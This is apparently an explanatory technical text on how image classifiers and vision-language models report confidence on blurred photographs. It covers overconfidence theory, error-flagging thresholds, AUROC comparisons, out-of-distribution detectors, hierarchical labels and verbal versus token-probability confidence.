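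When the algorithm changed pixels independently, its pictures looked like television static. AlexNet classified such a picture with at least 99% confidence for 45 labels, but the search failed for most labels, and the median confidence after 20,000 rounds was 21.59%. When the algorithm instead evolved a formula that drew regular patterns, the median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, and many pictures that people could not recognise scored 99.99% or more.

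The regular patterns often contained a feature that distinguishes one label from the others. The picture for "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background but no ball. Such a feature can be enough for high confidence, which depends only on how far the label's score exceeds those of the other labels. Nguyen and colleagues also found that removing repeated copies of the feature often lowered the confidence slightly, so the extra copies had contributed to it.

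Something similar could happen with blur. If blur removes a tiger's stripes but leaves a brown shape against green, and the network has learned to associate that combination with deer, the deer logit could end up far above the others. But this experiment doesn't show that blur usually has this effect. The algorithm kept whichever pictures raised the confidence, over thousands of rounds, and blur involves no such search. Even with that search, the algorithm found no high-confidence picture made of independent pixels for most labels. The pictures also have no right label, so they can't be used to measure how often a confident answer to a blurred photograph is wrong.

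*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common kind, must give high confidence to some unfamiliar inputs. A ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 both use it. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

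Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are only finitely many regions, and each is convex (a straight line can't leave it and come back), the input eventually enters a region and stays there. From that point, the logit for label $k$ is $\alpha\, w_k\cdot x+a_k$, with fixed weights $w_k$ and a fixed constant $a_k$, and its probability is

$$p_k(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne k}\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,(w_k-w_j)\cdot x-(a_k-a_j)\big)}.$$

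If $k$ is the label with the largest $w_k\cdot x$, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the confidence approaches 100%. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two labels have identical weights in the region. Rescaling the logits with a fixed temperature only delays the effect, because $\alpha$ can grow without bound.

The theorem depends on making a picture's values ever larger, whereas blur makes the picture flatter, because each blurred pixel lies between the darkest and the brightest of the pixels that went into it. Hein and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and $\alpha$ can't grow without limit.

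Their experiments come closer to blur, because they used random noise smoothed with a Gaussian filter (sigma 1 to 2.5) and stretched back to full contrast. A network trained on CIFAR-10 classified these patterns with a mean confidence of 82.5%, compared with 94.9% on its ordinary test pictures. Its mean confidence on pictures of house numbers, which aren't among its labels, was 80.0%. So confidence fell on unfamiliar pictures, but not by much, considering that no answer could be right. The same procedure gave lower figures for other training sets, such as 46.3% for a network trained on handwritten digits.

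None of these pictures is a blurred photograph of something on the label list. A blurred photograph of a tiger still contains some evidence for "tiger", and stretching the contrast of the noise undid one of the main effects of blur. The 82.5% figure shows that smoothness alone doesn't necessarily lower a network's confidence, but it doesn't measure how confident networks are when they misclassify blurred photographs.

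Hein and colleagues also trained networks to assign equal probability to every label when given noise. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on new noise of the same kind fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten labels, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. But its mean confidence on pictures from CIFAR-100 stayed at 76%. Low confidence on one kind of unfamiliar picture does not guarantee low confidence on another, so a tester can't use noise as a substitute for blurred photographs.

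## Using a confidence score to flag the errors

A system doesn't have to act on every answer its classifier gives. It can accept the answers with high confidence and flag the other images for a second look. This can work even if the confidence is too high overall, provided that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. To set up and test such a rule, a tester can follow these steps:

1. Choose a score. For an ordinary classifier, the simplest is the softmax probability of the chosen label (models that answer in words need other scores).
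2. Run the classifier on labelled images that nobody used to train it, and record the score of every answer and whether the answer was right.
3. Set the threshold as low as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit.
4. Apply the same threshold to new labelled images, both sharp and blurred.
5. Report the coverage, the error rate among accepted answers and the AUROC, separately for sharp images and for each strength of blur.

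For $n$ images with scores $s_i$, let $e_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. If $A(\tau)$ answers score at least $\tau$, the coverage and the error rate among accepted answers are

$$C(\tau)=\frac{A(\tau)}{n},\qquad R(\tau)=\frac{1}{A(\tau)}\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge\tau}e_i .$$

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) leaves $R(\tau)$ undefined when a threshold accepts nothing, because a value of zero would make a useless rule look perfect.

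### How many labelled images a threshold needs

A low error rate in step 3 may be luck. Suppose a tester picks one threshold in advance and it accepts $m$ labelled images without a mistake. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be $0.95^m$, which drops below 5% only when $m$ reaches 59. Thirty accepted answers without a mistake are therefore weak evidence that the error rate is under 5%. A tester who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one needs more images, because each extra threshold is another chance to get a low error rate by luck.

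Gogulapati's procedure accounts for both problems. It fixes the candidate thresholds on one set of images, then uses a second set to calculate a cautious upper limit on each threshold's error rate. It picks the threshold that accepts the most images among those whose limit meets the target. The study compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and required 95% certainty that all 315 limits held at once. Under that stricter standard, supporting a 5% target takes at least 171 images, even if none are misclassified.

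The test used a ResNet-18 that classified about 93% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. With 1,000 labelled images and a target error rate of 5%, a threshold on entropy accepted 84.8% of the test pictures, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. This was well below the target because the limits are conservative. With only 250 labelled images, a weaker score, based on how far a picture lies from typical pictures of its predicted label, could not meet the target at any threshold.

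Gogulapati trained only one network and tested it only on undamaged images. The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same population as the labelled ones, so it no longer applies once a camera goes out of focus.

### Why a threshold set on sharp images fails

A confidence threshold can fail badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. On 1,000 sharp photographs, 900 answers pass a threshold of 80%, and 5% of those 900 are wrong. The tester then applies the same threshold to the 1,000 blurred photographs from the calibration example, where 600 answers had high confidence.

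| | Sharp | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 900 | 600 |
| Wrong answers among them | 45 (5%) | 180 (30%) |
| Flagged images | 100 | 400 |

The threshold flags more answers when the photographs are blurred, reducing coverage from 90% to 60%. It catches 220 of the 400 errors but also flags 180 right answers. As a result, the error rate on blurred photographs falls only from 40% of all answers to 30% of accepted answers. Someone who relied on the 5% measured on sharp photographs would find six times as many errors among the accepted answers as expected.

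These counts don't determine the AUROC. The threshold passes 70% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. If all passing answers had one score and all flagged answers a lower one, the AUROC would be 0.625, with ties counted as half. With the full range of confidence scores, it could fall between 0.385 and 0.865, depending on how the right and wrong answers are ordered within the passing and flagged groups.

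Nor does a good AUROC guarantee a low error rate among accepted answers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of all answers that are wrong, and suppose the threshold accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. Then

$$R=\frac{\varepsilon b}{\varepsilon b+(1-\varepsilon)a}.$$

Suppose a confidence threshold accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, on sharp and blurred photographs alike. If the classifier gets 10% of the sharp photographs wrong, 4.7% of the accepted answers for them are wrong. If it gets half of the blurred ones wrong, 30.8% of the accepted answers for those are wrong. Confidence separates right from wrong answers equally well in both cases, but more wrong answers are accepted for blurred photographs because the classifier makes more errors on them.

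The remedy is to choose the threshold using labelled photographs blurred like those the system will process. The new threshold will usually be higher, so it will also flag more correct answers. If too many wrong answers have confidence near 100%, there may be no threshold that meets the target at a useful coverage.

### How well softmax confidence ranks answers

Using softmax confidence to detect errors goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017). Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, credit them with showing that the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

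Later researchers proposed many alternatives to softmax confidence but often tested them on other problems. Jaeger and colleagues found four separate fields of research, each with its own measures and methods for comparison. They argue that most applications can't realistically assume that only shifts that change the label cause failures, so a test should also include shifts that don't, such as blur. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, cite that work as confirming that no other score computed from the logits consistently outperforms softmax confidence.

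Shin and Kim ran five networks on ImageNet-C, measured AUROC for each of its four kinds of blur at each severity, and averaged the results. The table compares softmax confidence with three detectors of unfamiliar images and with Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, all of which are explained below.

| Network | Softmax, sharp | Softmax, blur | Energy, blur | Mahalanobis, blur | Nearest neighbour, blur | CANARY, blur |
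|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.782 | 0.410 | 0.477 | 0.854 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.828 | 0.783 | 0.730 | 0.623 | 0.830 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.839 | 0.693 | 0.795 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.770 | 0.809 | 0.752 | 0.853 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.826 | 0.699 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.832 |

Blur lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence by only 0.02 to 0.05. On blurred photographs, a randomly chosen correct answer still had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83 to 85% of the time. This is good evidence that confidence stays informative under blur. It is also consistent with the threshold failure described above, because blur creates many more errors even if it barely changes the ranking.

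For four of the five networks, softmax confidence still had a lower AUROC on blur than on noise, weather effects or digital damage such as JPEG compression. Blur also lowered AUROC more on small pictures. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC fell from 0.875 on undamaged pictures to 0.786 on blurred ones. Each of these measurements compares images with the same kind and severity of blur, so a tester whose system receives both sharp and blurred photographs should also measure AUROC on a mixture of the two.

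The choice among the simplest scores matters little. Kalita and Singh compared several on undamaged images, using four convolutional networks on each of four data sets. The average AUROC was 0.876 for softmax confidence, 0.874 for the gap between the two highest logits, and 0.870 for entropy, but only 0.804 for the highest logit alone. Gogulapati also found almost no difference between softmax confidence and entropy, both at 0.923.

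### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number. It is the easiest change a tester can make, since it needs some labelled images but no retraining. It leaves every predicted label the same, so it corrects no mistakes, and it does little to separate mistakes from correct predictions. In Kalita and Singh's comparison, AUROC was 0.876 both before and after temperature scaling.

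Rescaling with a temperature of 2 lowered the confidence of the invented "deer" answer from 91% to 69%, below a threshold of 80%. But a right answer with the same pattern of logits would also drop to 69%, so the system would flag both. A tester could have flagged the same two answers by raising the original threshold above 91%. The benefit of temperature scaling is better calibration, which makes the threshold easier to interpret. This benefit is smaller under strong distortion if the temperature was fitted on undistorted images.

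Changing the temperature can slightly change how images rank by confidence, because confidence depends on how many other logits are close to the top one. Suppose a classifier has 40 labels. One image's top logit is 2 above the second-highest and far above the rest, while another image's top logit is 4 above each of the other 39. At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 88% and 58%. At 0.5, they are 98.2% and 98.7%, so the second image ranks higher. Such reversals were evidently too rare or too evenly balanced to affect Kalita and Singh's averages.

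### Averaging several networks

Unlike temperature scaling, an ensemble of separately trained networks can change the labels as well as the ranking. Suppose three of five networks give a blurred tiger 90% "deer" and 5% "tiger", while the other two give it 5% "deer" and 90% "tiger". The average is 56% "deer" and 39% "tiger". The label is still wrong, but a threshold of 80% now flags it.

The method depends on the networks making different mistakes. If the five networks, all trained on the same sharp photographs, each give "deer" 90%, the average is also 90%. Training and running five networks also takes about five times as much computation as one. Ensembles gave the best calibration under strong distortion in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, so the extra computation may be worthwhile where errors have serious consequences.

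Training several copies of only the last layer takes less computation than training several whole networks. In Kalita and Singh's tests on undamaged images, five such copies had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for one. The small gain is unsurprising because all the copies receive the same output from the earlier layers, which limits how much their predictions can differ. If blur changed that output, it would change it for every copy. The result is therefore only weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks.

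Another option that takes little compute is to run one network on several versions of the same picture, such as a mirror image and copies shifted by two pixels, and average the probabilities. This raised AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on undamaged pictures for 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. It made no difference for 13 other networks with only the last layer trained on CIFAR-10.

### Checking whether the label survives small changes

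Kalita and Singh tested whether a network's answer is more reliable when it stays stable under six small changes to the image: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their score combined how often the label stayed the same with how much the confidence moved. On undamaged images, it detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of networks they tried, and it required seven runs of the network per image instead of one.

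Their explanation is that confidence already contains most of this information. Let $\gamma$ be the lead of the highest logit over the second, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in all the logits after a small change to the picture. The label can switch only if

$$\gamma\le\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert .$$

A "deer" answer with a lead of 3 can't switch unless $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is at least 2.1. The check could still add information if wrong answers moved further than right ones with the same lead. Kalita and Singh tested this on undamaged images with similar leads, and the size of the movement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

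On noisy pictures, the check beat the lead by 0.05 to 0.11, but on blurred pictures it was about 0.04 worse. A model trained on other kinds of damage to combine the check with confidence had an AUROC 0.046 lower on blurred pictures than a model using confidence alone. So if a network confidently labels a blurred picture "deer" and keeps that label after a little more blur, that is poor evidence that the animal is a deer.

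### Detecting unfamiliar images

A blurred photograph may look unlike anything in the training set even when the classifier is confident. Some detectors try to measure this directly. The energy score, which *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses as one of its methods for comparison, is

$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_k),$$

where lower energy means a more familiar image. Energy can therefore reveal a general fall in the logits that softmax conceals. In the earlier example with three labels, the sharp tiger has an energy of −6.0, the tiger labelled "deer" at 91% has −4.1, and the one labelled "deer" at 48% has −2.2. A limit of −5 would flag both errors, including the confident one.

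Other detectors use the features, the list of numbers that enters the network's last layer. The Mahalanobis method measures how far a picture's features lie from the average for each label, allowing for how much the features normally vary. The nearest-neighbour method measures how far they lie from the features of the most similar training pictures. Neither method requires retraining the classifier, but both need features from the training pictures.

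All three scores had a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on blurred photographs for every network in Shin and Kim's table. For ViT-B/16, two of the three had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate misclassified images as more familiar than correctly classified ones. Using either of those two scores to flag errors would be worse than flagging at random.

Such detectors check whether an image differs from the training photographs, and a heavily blurred tiger differs from them whether the classifier calls it "tiger" or "deer". *GEM-FI* (2026) found that its uncertainty scores generally distinguished damaged from clean pictures more easily as the damage increased. That helps in detecting that a camera has gone out of focus. But flagging all 1,000 blurred photographs in the invented batch would reject 600 right answers along with the 400 errors.

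CANARY tries to add only the information that softmax confidence lacks. It works in four steps:

1. It removes from the features the 512 directions in which they vary most across correctly classified training pictures.
2. In the directions that remain, it measures the distance to the hundredth-nearest training picture with the *predicted* label.
3. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, so that they are on the same scale.
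4. It combines the two, giving softmax confidence 70 to 95% of the weight, depending on the network.

On blurred images, CANARY raised AUROC by less than 0.001 for ViT-B/16 and by about 0.007 for Swin-B. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) treats a reversal between two scores as material only if it is at least 0.01, and all of CANARY's gains on blur are smaller than that. Once the training features are available, the method adds only about 50 microseconds per image and 0.6 GB of stored data for ViT-B/16. But Shin and Kim acknowledge that it can't detect an error if the image looks typical of the wrong label. If blur makes a tiger's features closely resemble a deer's, CANARY will miss the mistake too.

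### Measuring the blur itself

A system can also measure sharpness without using the classifier. A common method compares each pixel with its neighbours and takes the variance of the differences. In a single row of pixels, the difference is

$$D(x)=I(x-1)-2I(x)+I(x+1).$$

For the sharp edge 0, 0, 0, 200, 200, 200, the second differences at the four inner pixels are 0, 200, −200, 0, and their variance is 20,000. For the blurred edge 0, 0, 50, 150, 200, 200, they are 50, 50, −50, −50, and their variance is 2,500, an eighth as large.

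The calculation is fast and needs no labels, but the score also depends on what the picture shows. A sharp photograph of an elephant against a clear sky contains little fine detail and may score low. A blurred tiger behind sharp grass may score high, and so may a noisy picture. Measuring only the region around the animal reduces the effect of the grass, if the system can find the animal. The tester should also measure after resizing, because the network receives the resized image.

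A measurement of sharpness is best used to choose the confidence threshold, since even a perfect measurement wouldn't identify which answers are wrong. A tester can use labelled photographs at several strengths of blur to set a separate threshold for each range of sharpness, so that sharp photographs don't have to meet the stricter standard that blurred ones need. Each range needs enough labelled photographs to set its threshold.

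A system can also use confidence to detect a change in the whole stream of images. In the invented example, the share of flagged photographs rises from 10% to 40%, which the system can detect without the correct answers. Kalita and Singh set alarms for damaged images using some kinds of damage and tested them on others. An alarm based on softmax confidence had a balanced accuracy of 0.94, where chance is 0.5. Such an alarm can prompt someone to clean or refocus the camera, even if the system can't identify which of its answers are wrong.

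### Moving towards even probabilities

Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, proposed a classifier that in effect uses a different temperature for each image. Its probabilities have the form

$$\hat p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{P_{\text{train}}(x)}{P_{\text{use}}(x)}\,z_y(x)\right),$$

where $z_y(x)$ is the score for label $y$, and the fraction compares how common images like $x$ are in training with how common they are in use. If such images are rare in training but common in use, the fraction is close to zero. All the labels then get nearly equal probability.

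The formula comes from an imaginary game. The classifier chooses probabilities to keep its loss low on the images it is used on, while an opponent chooses how the labels behave to make that loss high. The opponent's labels must match statistics measured on the training images. This leaves the opponent little freedom where there are many training images, but where there are few, it can make the labels almost unpredictable, and the classifier's safest response is to spread its probability evenly across them.

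For the invented "deer" answer at 91%, a fraction of 0.1 reduces the lead from 3 to 0.3 and the confidence to 40%, so the system would flag it. But a confident right answer on an equally unfamiliar image would lose confidence in the same way, so the method would flag some right answers along with the confident errors.

The fraction is also hard to estimate for photographs, which contain many thousands of pixel values. An estimate that misses the blur will leave the confidence high, and one that is changed by something harmless, such as a new background, will lower it without good reason. Because the fraction is used in both training and the final formula, a tester can't simply add the method to a finished network.

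### What to do with a flagged image

Retaking the photograph is the best response if the subject is still there, because a sharper picture captures detail that a confidence score cannot recover. A phone app can prompt its user to hold still and try again. An automatic camera can take several pictures at once and pass the sharpest to the system.

In Davey's interview, Ziebart says that an uncertain system should ask for more information, as a person would. But there isn't always time to take a second picture, and a self-driving car can't wait for a person to reply. Davey suggests that the car might instead slow down and watch how other cars react. The safe response depends on what the software controls, and the developer has to choose it before setting a confidence threshold.

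If people review the flagged images, the confidence threshold has to match the number they can handle. In the invented example, blur raises the number of flagged photographs from 100 per thousand to 400, and the network had classified 180 of those 400 correctly. Reviewers also need to be able to answer "can't tell". Otherwise they will have to guess when blur has removed the necessary detail, and their guesses will be recorded as if they were reliable.

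A third response is to give a broader label. If a classifier can't tell whether a blurred animal is a tiger or a dog, "carnivore" may still be right and useful. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) studies rules for choosing labels from a tree such as one where "tiger" comes under "carnivore" and "carnivore" under "animal". The probability of a broad label is the sum of the probabilities of the specific labels below it.

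One of these, the majority rule, gives the most specific label with a probability above 50%. The reason for 50% is simple if the cost of an answer is its distance from the right label in the tree. Moving down one level brings the answer one step closer if the narrower label is right, with probability $p$, and takes it one step further away otherwise. The move is worthwhile if $p>1-p$. If each extra level of detail also carries a penalty $c$, the condition becomes

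$$p>\frac{1+c}{2}.$$

A penalty of 0.6 therefore raises the required probability to 80%.

In the second blurred case of the three-label example, the classifier gave "deer" 48%, "tiger" 29% and "dog" 24%. No single label reaches 50%, but "tiger" and "dog" together have just over half. The majority rule therefore gives "carnivore", which is right even though the most probable specific label was wrong. If the rule required a probability of 80%, it would give "animal". In the first case, "deer" has 91%, so both versions of the rule wrongly give "deer", because using broader labels doesn't correct an error made with such high confidence.

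Plaud and colleagues illustrate the effect with a photograph of a golden retriever, blurred with a sigma of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and classified by VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-16. The usual rule, which always gives a specific label, was wrong at the two strongest blurs. The majority rule gave broader labels as the blur increased, ending with "carnivore". Another rule, designed for a measure that rewards detail as well as correctness, went from "golden retriever" to "hunting dog". "Carnivore" and "hunting dog" are both correct, but "hunting dog" is more informative.

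They also blurred whole test sets, with label trees covering 608 kinds of object and 1,010 species, and averaged results over many networks. As the blur increased, the simpler rules fell further behind the rules designed for each measure. On sharp pictures, the designed rules improved most scores by only 1 to 5%, because a confident classifier leaves little to decide. The calculation takes microseconds and needs no retraining. But the designed rules are optimal only if the classifier's probabilities are correct, so an overconfident classifier will still give answers that are too specific.

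### A field example from wildlife cameras

*Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies a threshold of this kind to photographs from motion-activated cameras in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. The system accepts a ResNet-50's high-confidence answers, has people label the rest, and then retrains the network on both sets of labels. It measures confidence with the energy score because it also has to detect species that the network hasn't learned.

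Energy was much better than softmax confidence at catching new species, but no better at catching mistakes about known ones. On photographs of known species, each score accepted about 80% of the network's answers, and about 91% of the accepted answers were right with either score. Energy flagged 90.1% of photographs from 14 categories missing from the network's label set, while softmax flagged only 59.3%. However, the network had been trained on other photographs from those 14 categories. In a later batch, energy flagged 75.7% of photographs from categories absent from the network's training data.

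Miao and colleagues then ran the system on 623,333 new photographs. It accepted 78.7% of them, leaving about 133,000 for people to label. They estimate that an expert needs about 200 working days to label a million photographs, so the system would reduce the work from about 125 days to 27.

Two experts checked 1,000 randomly chosen accepted answers and found 88.6% of them right, an error rate of about 11%, or between 9 and 13% allowing for chance. Across all the accepted photographs, that would be roughly 56,000 unflagged errors. That error rate may be tolerable for counting common animals, but it could badly distort the count of a rare one. Since the system also trains on its accepted answers, Miao and colleagues recommend regular random checks to stop errors from spreading to later versions.

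They report that the network mostly had low confidence when an animal was distorted, partly out of the picture or hard to see. This supports using a threshold, but they give no separate figures for blur. Two of the examples they print are confident mistakes on photographs of obscured animals.

Many other apparent high-confidence errors were mistakes in the human labels. Volunteers had labelled one photograph "warthog", but it contained no warthog. The network classified it as "vervet monkey", and an expert found the monkey in a lower corner. In another picture, the network identified an elephant from its trunk and a leg, while the volunteers had answered "unknown". Miao and colleagues don't say in how many of the disagreements the experts judged the network correct.

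A tester should therefore examine the confident errors before counting them, especially if volunteers supplied the labels. But correcting only the disagreements favours the network, because it misses every photograph that the volunteers and the network both got wrong. The check of 1,000 random answers avoids this problem because the experts also checked answers that nobody had disputed.

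## Reading confidence from models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a softmax probability for every token in its vocabulary. An ordinary classifier gives the label "deer" one probability for the blurred tiger, but a vision-language model could write "deer", "a deer" or "It looks like a deer asleep in the grass", each with a different probability, so no single number corresponds to a classifier's confidence. Testers use either the probability of the words the model wrote or a percentage they ask the model to state.

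### What the two scores measure

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this product shrinks as answers get longer. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, uses the geometric mean instead. For an answer $s$ with $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{conf}(s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(s_t\mid s_{<t},x)\right),$$

where $x$ is the image and the question, and $s_{<t}$ is the part of the answer that comes before token $t$.

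A high score may only mean that the sentence was easy to continue. One of Erol's questions is how many wheels are visible. The right answer is six, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote, "In the image, there are two wheels visible on the motorcycle in the foreground." Only the word "two" answers the question. Suppose each word is one token, "two" has a probability of 60%, and the other 13 words have 99.9% each (invented figures). The sentence would then score 96%, while "two" alone would score 60%.

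The score can also be low for reasons unrelated to the image. If "deer", "stag" and "buck" would all fit, the probability is split among them and none scores high. Text the model has already written also affects the score, because an answer can follow almost inevitably from reasoning that misdescribes the picture. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports that when models reasoned step by step before answering, six of eight had word probabilities at or near 100% however badly the researchers had corrupted the input.

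Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this trouble. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, give each option a letter, take the model's probability of producing each letter as its first token, and rescale these probabilities to sum to one. The result is close to an ordinary classifier's softmax confidence over a short label set.

A stated percentage is text the model generates, so it may reflect a tendency to write certain numbers. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B rated its confidence in what it saw from 0 to 10. When the researchers varied parts of the text leading up to the rating, the distribution of ratings hardly changed in about 64 to 73% of cases. The rating could still depend on the image, but it often depended little on the model's account of the image. Makers of commercial models don't always give access to token probabilities,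 so a stated percentage may be the only score a tester can get.

### Stated confidence under defocus blur

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, three commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. They asked 36 easy questions about everyday photographs, such as the colour of a plane, 29 hard questions about scenes in Japan, and 13 counting questions. They repeated each question with defocus blur, noise and JPEG compression at five severities. They left out motion and zoom blur because these might change the meaning of a picture.

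On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage increased, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. Average confidence was higher than accuracy for every model. Under defocus blur, however, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose very little on the easy questions, but it rose clearly on the hard ones, where blur caused more mistakes. On the hard questions, a straight line fitted to the ECE against blur severity explained 95% of its variation for Claude, 70% for Gemini and 68% for GPT-4 Vision, compared with 54%, 11% and 28% on the easy questions.

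Those percentages describe how steadily the ECE rose, not by how much. Borszukovszki and colleagues show the accuracies and ECEs themselves in charts. With only 29 hard questions, one answer changes the accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, so small differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

One photograph shows the pattern well. It shows the Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto, and the question was where someone had taken it. These are Claude's answers as the defocus blur increased:

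| Severity | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Togetsukyo Bridge, Kyoto | 90% |
| 1 | Kyoto | 80% |
| 2 | Kyoto | 75% |
| 3 | Kyoto | 70% |
| 4 | Lake Como, Italy | 75% |
| 5 | Lake | 60% |

Confidence fell as the picture became blurrier, but it rose by 5 points when the model changed its answer to "Lake Como", which was wrong. A threshold of 70% would accept this answer along with the four right ones, while a threshold of 80% would flag it and two of the right ones.

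Some of the overconfidence was unrelated to blur. For the counting questions, the models had to give a range that they were 95% confident contained the true number. Usually, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it, even for undamaged photographs.

The models sometimes declined to answer, and Borszukovszki and colleagues left those cases out of both accuracy and ECE. Under defocus blur, GPT-4 Vision declined far more often than the other two models and also had the lowest ECE. The two results are connected, because leaving out refusals can lower ECE. Suppose a model answers 30 questions with a stated confidence of 80% and gets 12 right. Its accuracy is 40%, which is 40 points below its confidence. If it declines ten of the questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the remaining 20 rises to 60%, and the gap halves with the same stated confidence. A tester should therefore report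 refusals as lost coverage, next to the ECE.

### Word probability and Gaussian blur

Erol's March 2026 study compares two models small enough for phones and similar devices. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, and SmolVLM2-500M has about half a billion. Both answered 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs, and captioned 2,000 photographs from the COCO collection.

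| Model | VQAv2 accuracy | VQAv2 ECE | COCO accuracy | COCO ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.6% | 0.443 | 91.0% | 0.087 |
| SmolVLM2-500M | 47.8% | 0.228 | 92.2% | 0.431 |

The caption scoring was generous, because a caption counted as right if it shared at least one content word with the reference caption. All the figures in the table are for unaltered photographs.

For the blur test, Erol chose 100 images that both models had answered correctly and blurred them with a 5 by 5 kernel and a sigma of 2. Each model then got 97 right, a loss of 3 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 7. An uncompressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 97 right both before and after the blur. Compression may therefore make the model more sensitive to blur, but a difference of three images is too small to confirm this.

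The blur was also milder than a sigma of 2 suggests. A 5 by 5 kernel reaches only 2 pixels from its centre, so it cuts off the bell curve at one sigma, leaving a blur with a spread of about 1.3 pixels. On a photograph 640 pixels across, that is equivalent to less than half a pixel at the 224-pixel width many classifiers use. The test also used only images that were easy for both models, so the small loss is weak evidence of how they would perform on a badly focused photograph.

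Erol reports accuracy on the blurred images but not confidence. On unaltered photographs, all 2,000 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's VQAv2 answers had confidence scores above 0.9, with a mean of 0.999, although 44.4% of them were wrong. This result is therefore not evidence of an effect of blur.

### Why a nearly constant score cannot flag errors

If every answer has the same score $c$, as with the share-price model that always gave 0.95, any threshold either accepts all the answers or flags all of them. The ECE is then the difference between $c$ and the accuracy. This matches Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results almost exactly. On VQAv2, its mean score of 0.999 minus its accuracy of 0.556 is 0.443. On COCO, its mean score was 0.998, and its ECE was much lower because its accuracy was higher.

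The scores can vary only slightly. With a mean of 0.999 and a maximum possible score of 1, at most about 15% of the answers could have scored below 0.99, even allowing for rounding. Even if all of those answers were wrong and a threshold of 0.99 rejected them, about 35% of the accepted answers would still be wrong. A higher threshold could work only if tiny differences, such as 0.9992 against 0.9996, separated right answers from wrong ones. Erol concludes that the score is useless for flagging errors on this task, but gives no AUROC that would rule out this possibility.

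Erol also cautions that the score mixes confidence with fluency, and that training a model to follow instructions can push the probabilities in short answers close to 1. In long captions, less predictable words probably lowered SmolVLM2's scores, which would help explain its high ECE on COCO. But predictable wording can't fully explain a score of 0.999. For the 14-word sentence about the wheels to score that high, "two" would need a probability of at least 98.6%, even if every other word had 100%.

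### Both scores on the same answers

Word probability can be much more useful than a stated percentage. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers, under six kinds of damage, including horizontal motion blur. The model's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. At the strongest motion blur, it got 93 photographs right. The AUROC was 0.57 for stated confidence and 0.96 for average word probability.

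Only seven answers were wrong in that condition, but the 95% interval for the AUROC of word probability, 0.90 to 1.00, is well above chance. For another small model, SmolVLM, the AUROC under the same blur was 0.68, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.94, so word probability may have been no better than guessing. Ferdous also acknowledges that the prompt, which contained a sample reply with a confidence of 85, may have contributed to Qwen2-VL-2B's nearly constant percentages.

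A follow-up, Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, compared three versions of Qwen2-VL on the same kinds of damage. These are averages over undamaged photographs and all 18 combinations of damage and severity:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC, word probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, uncompressed | 90.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 2 billion weights, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
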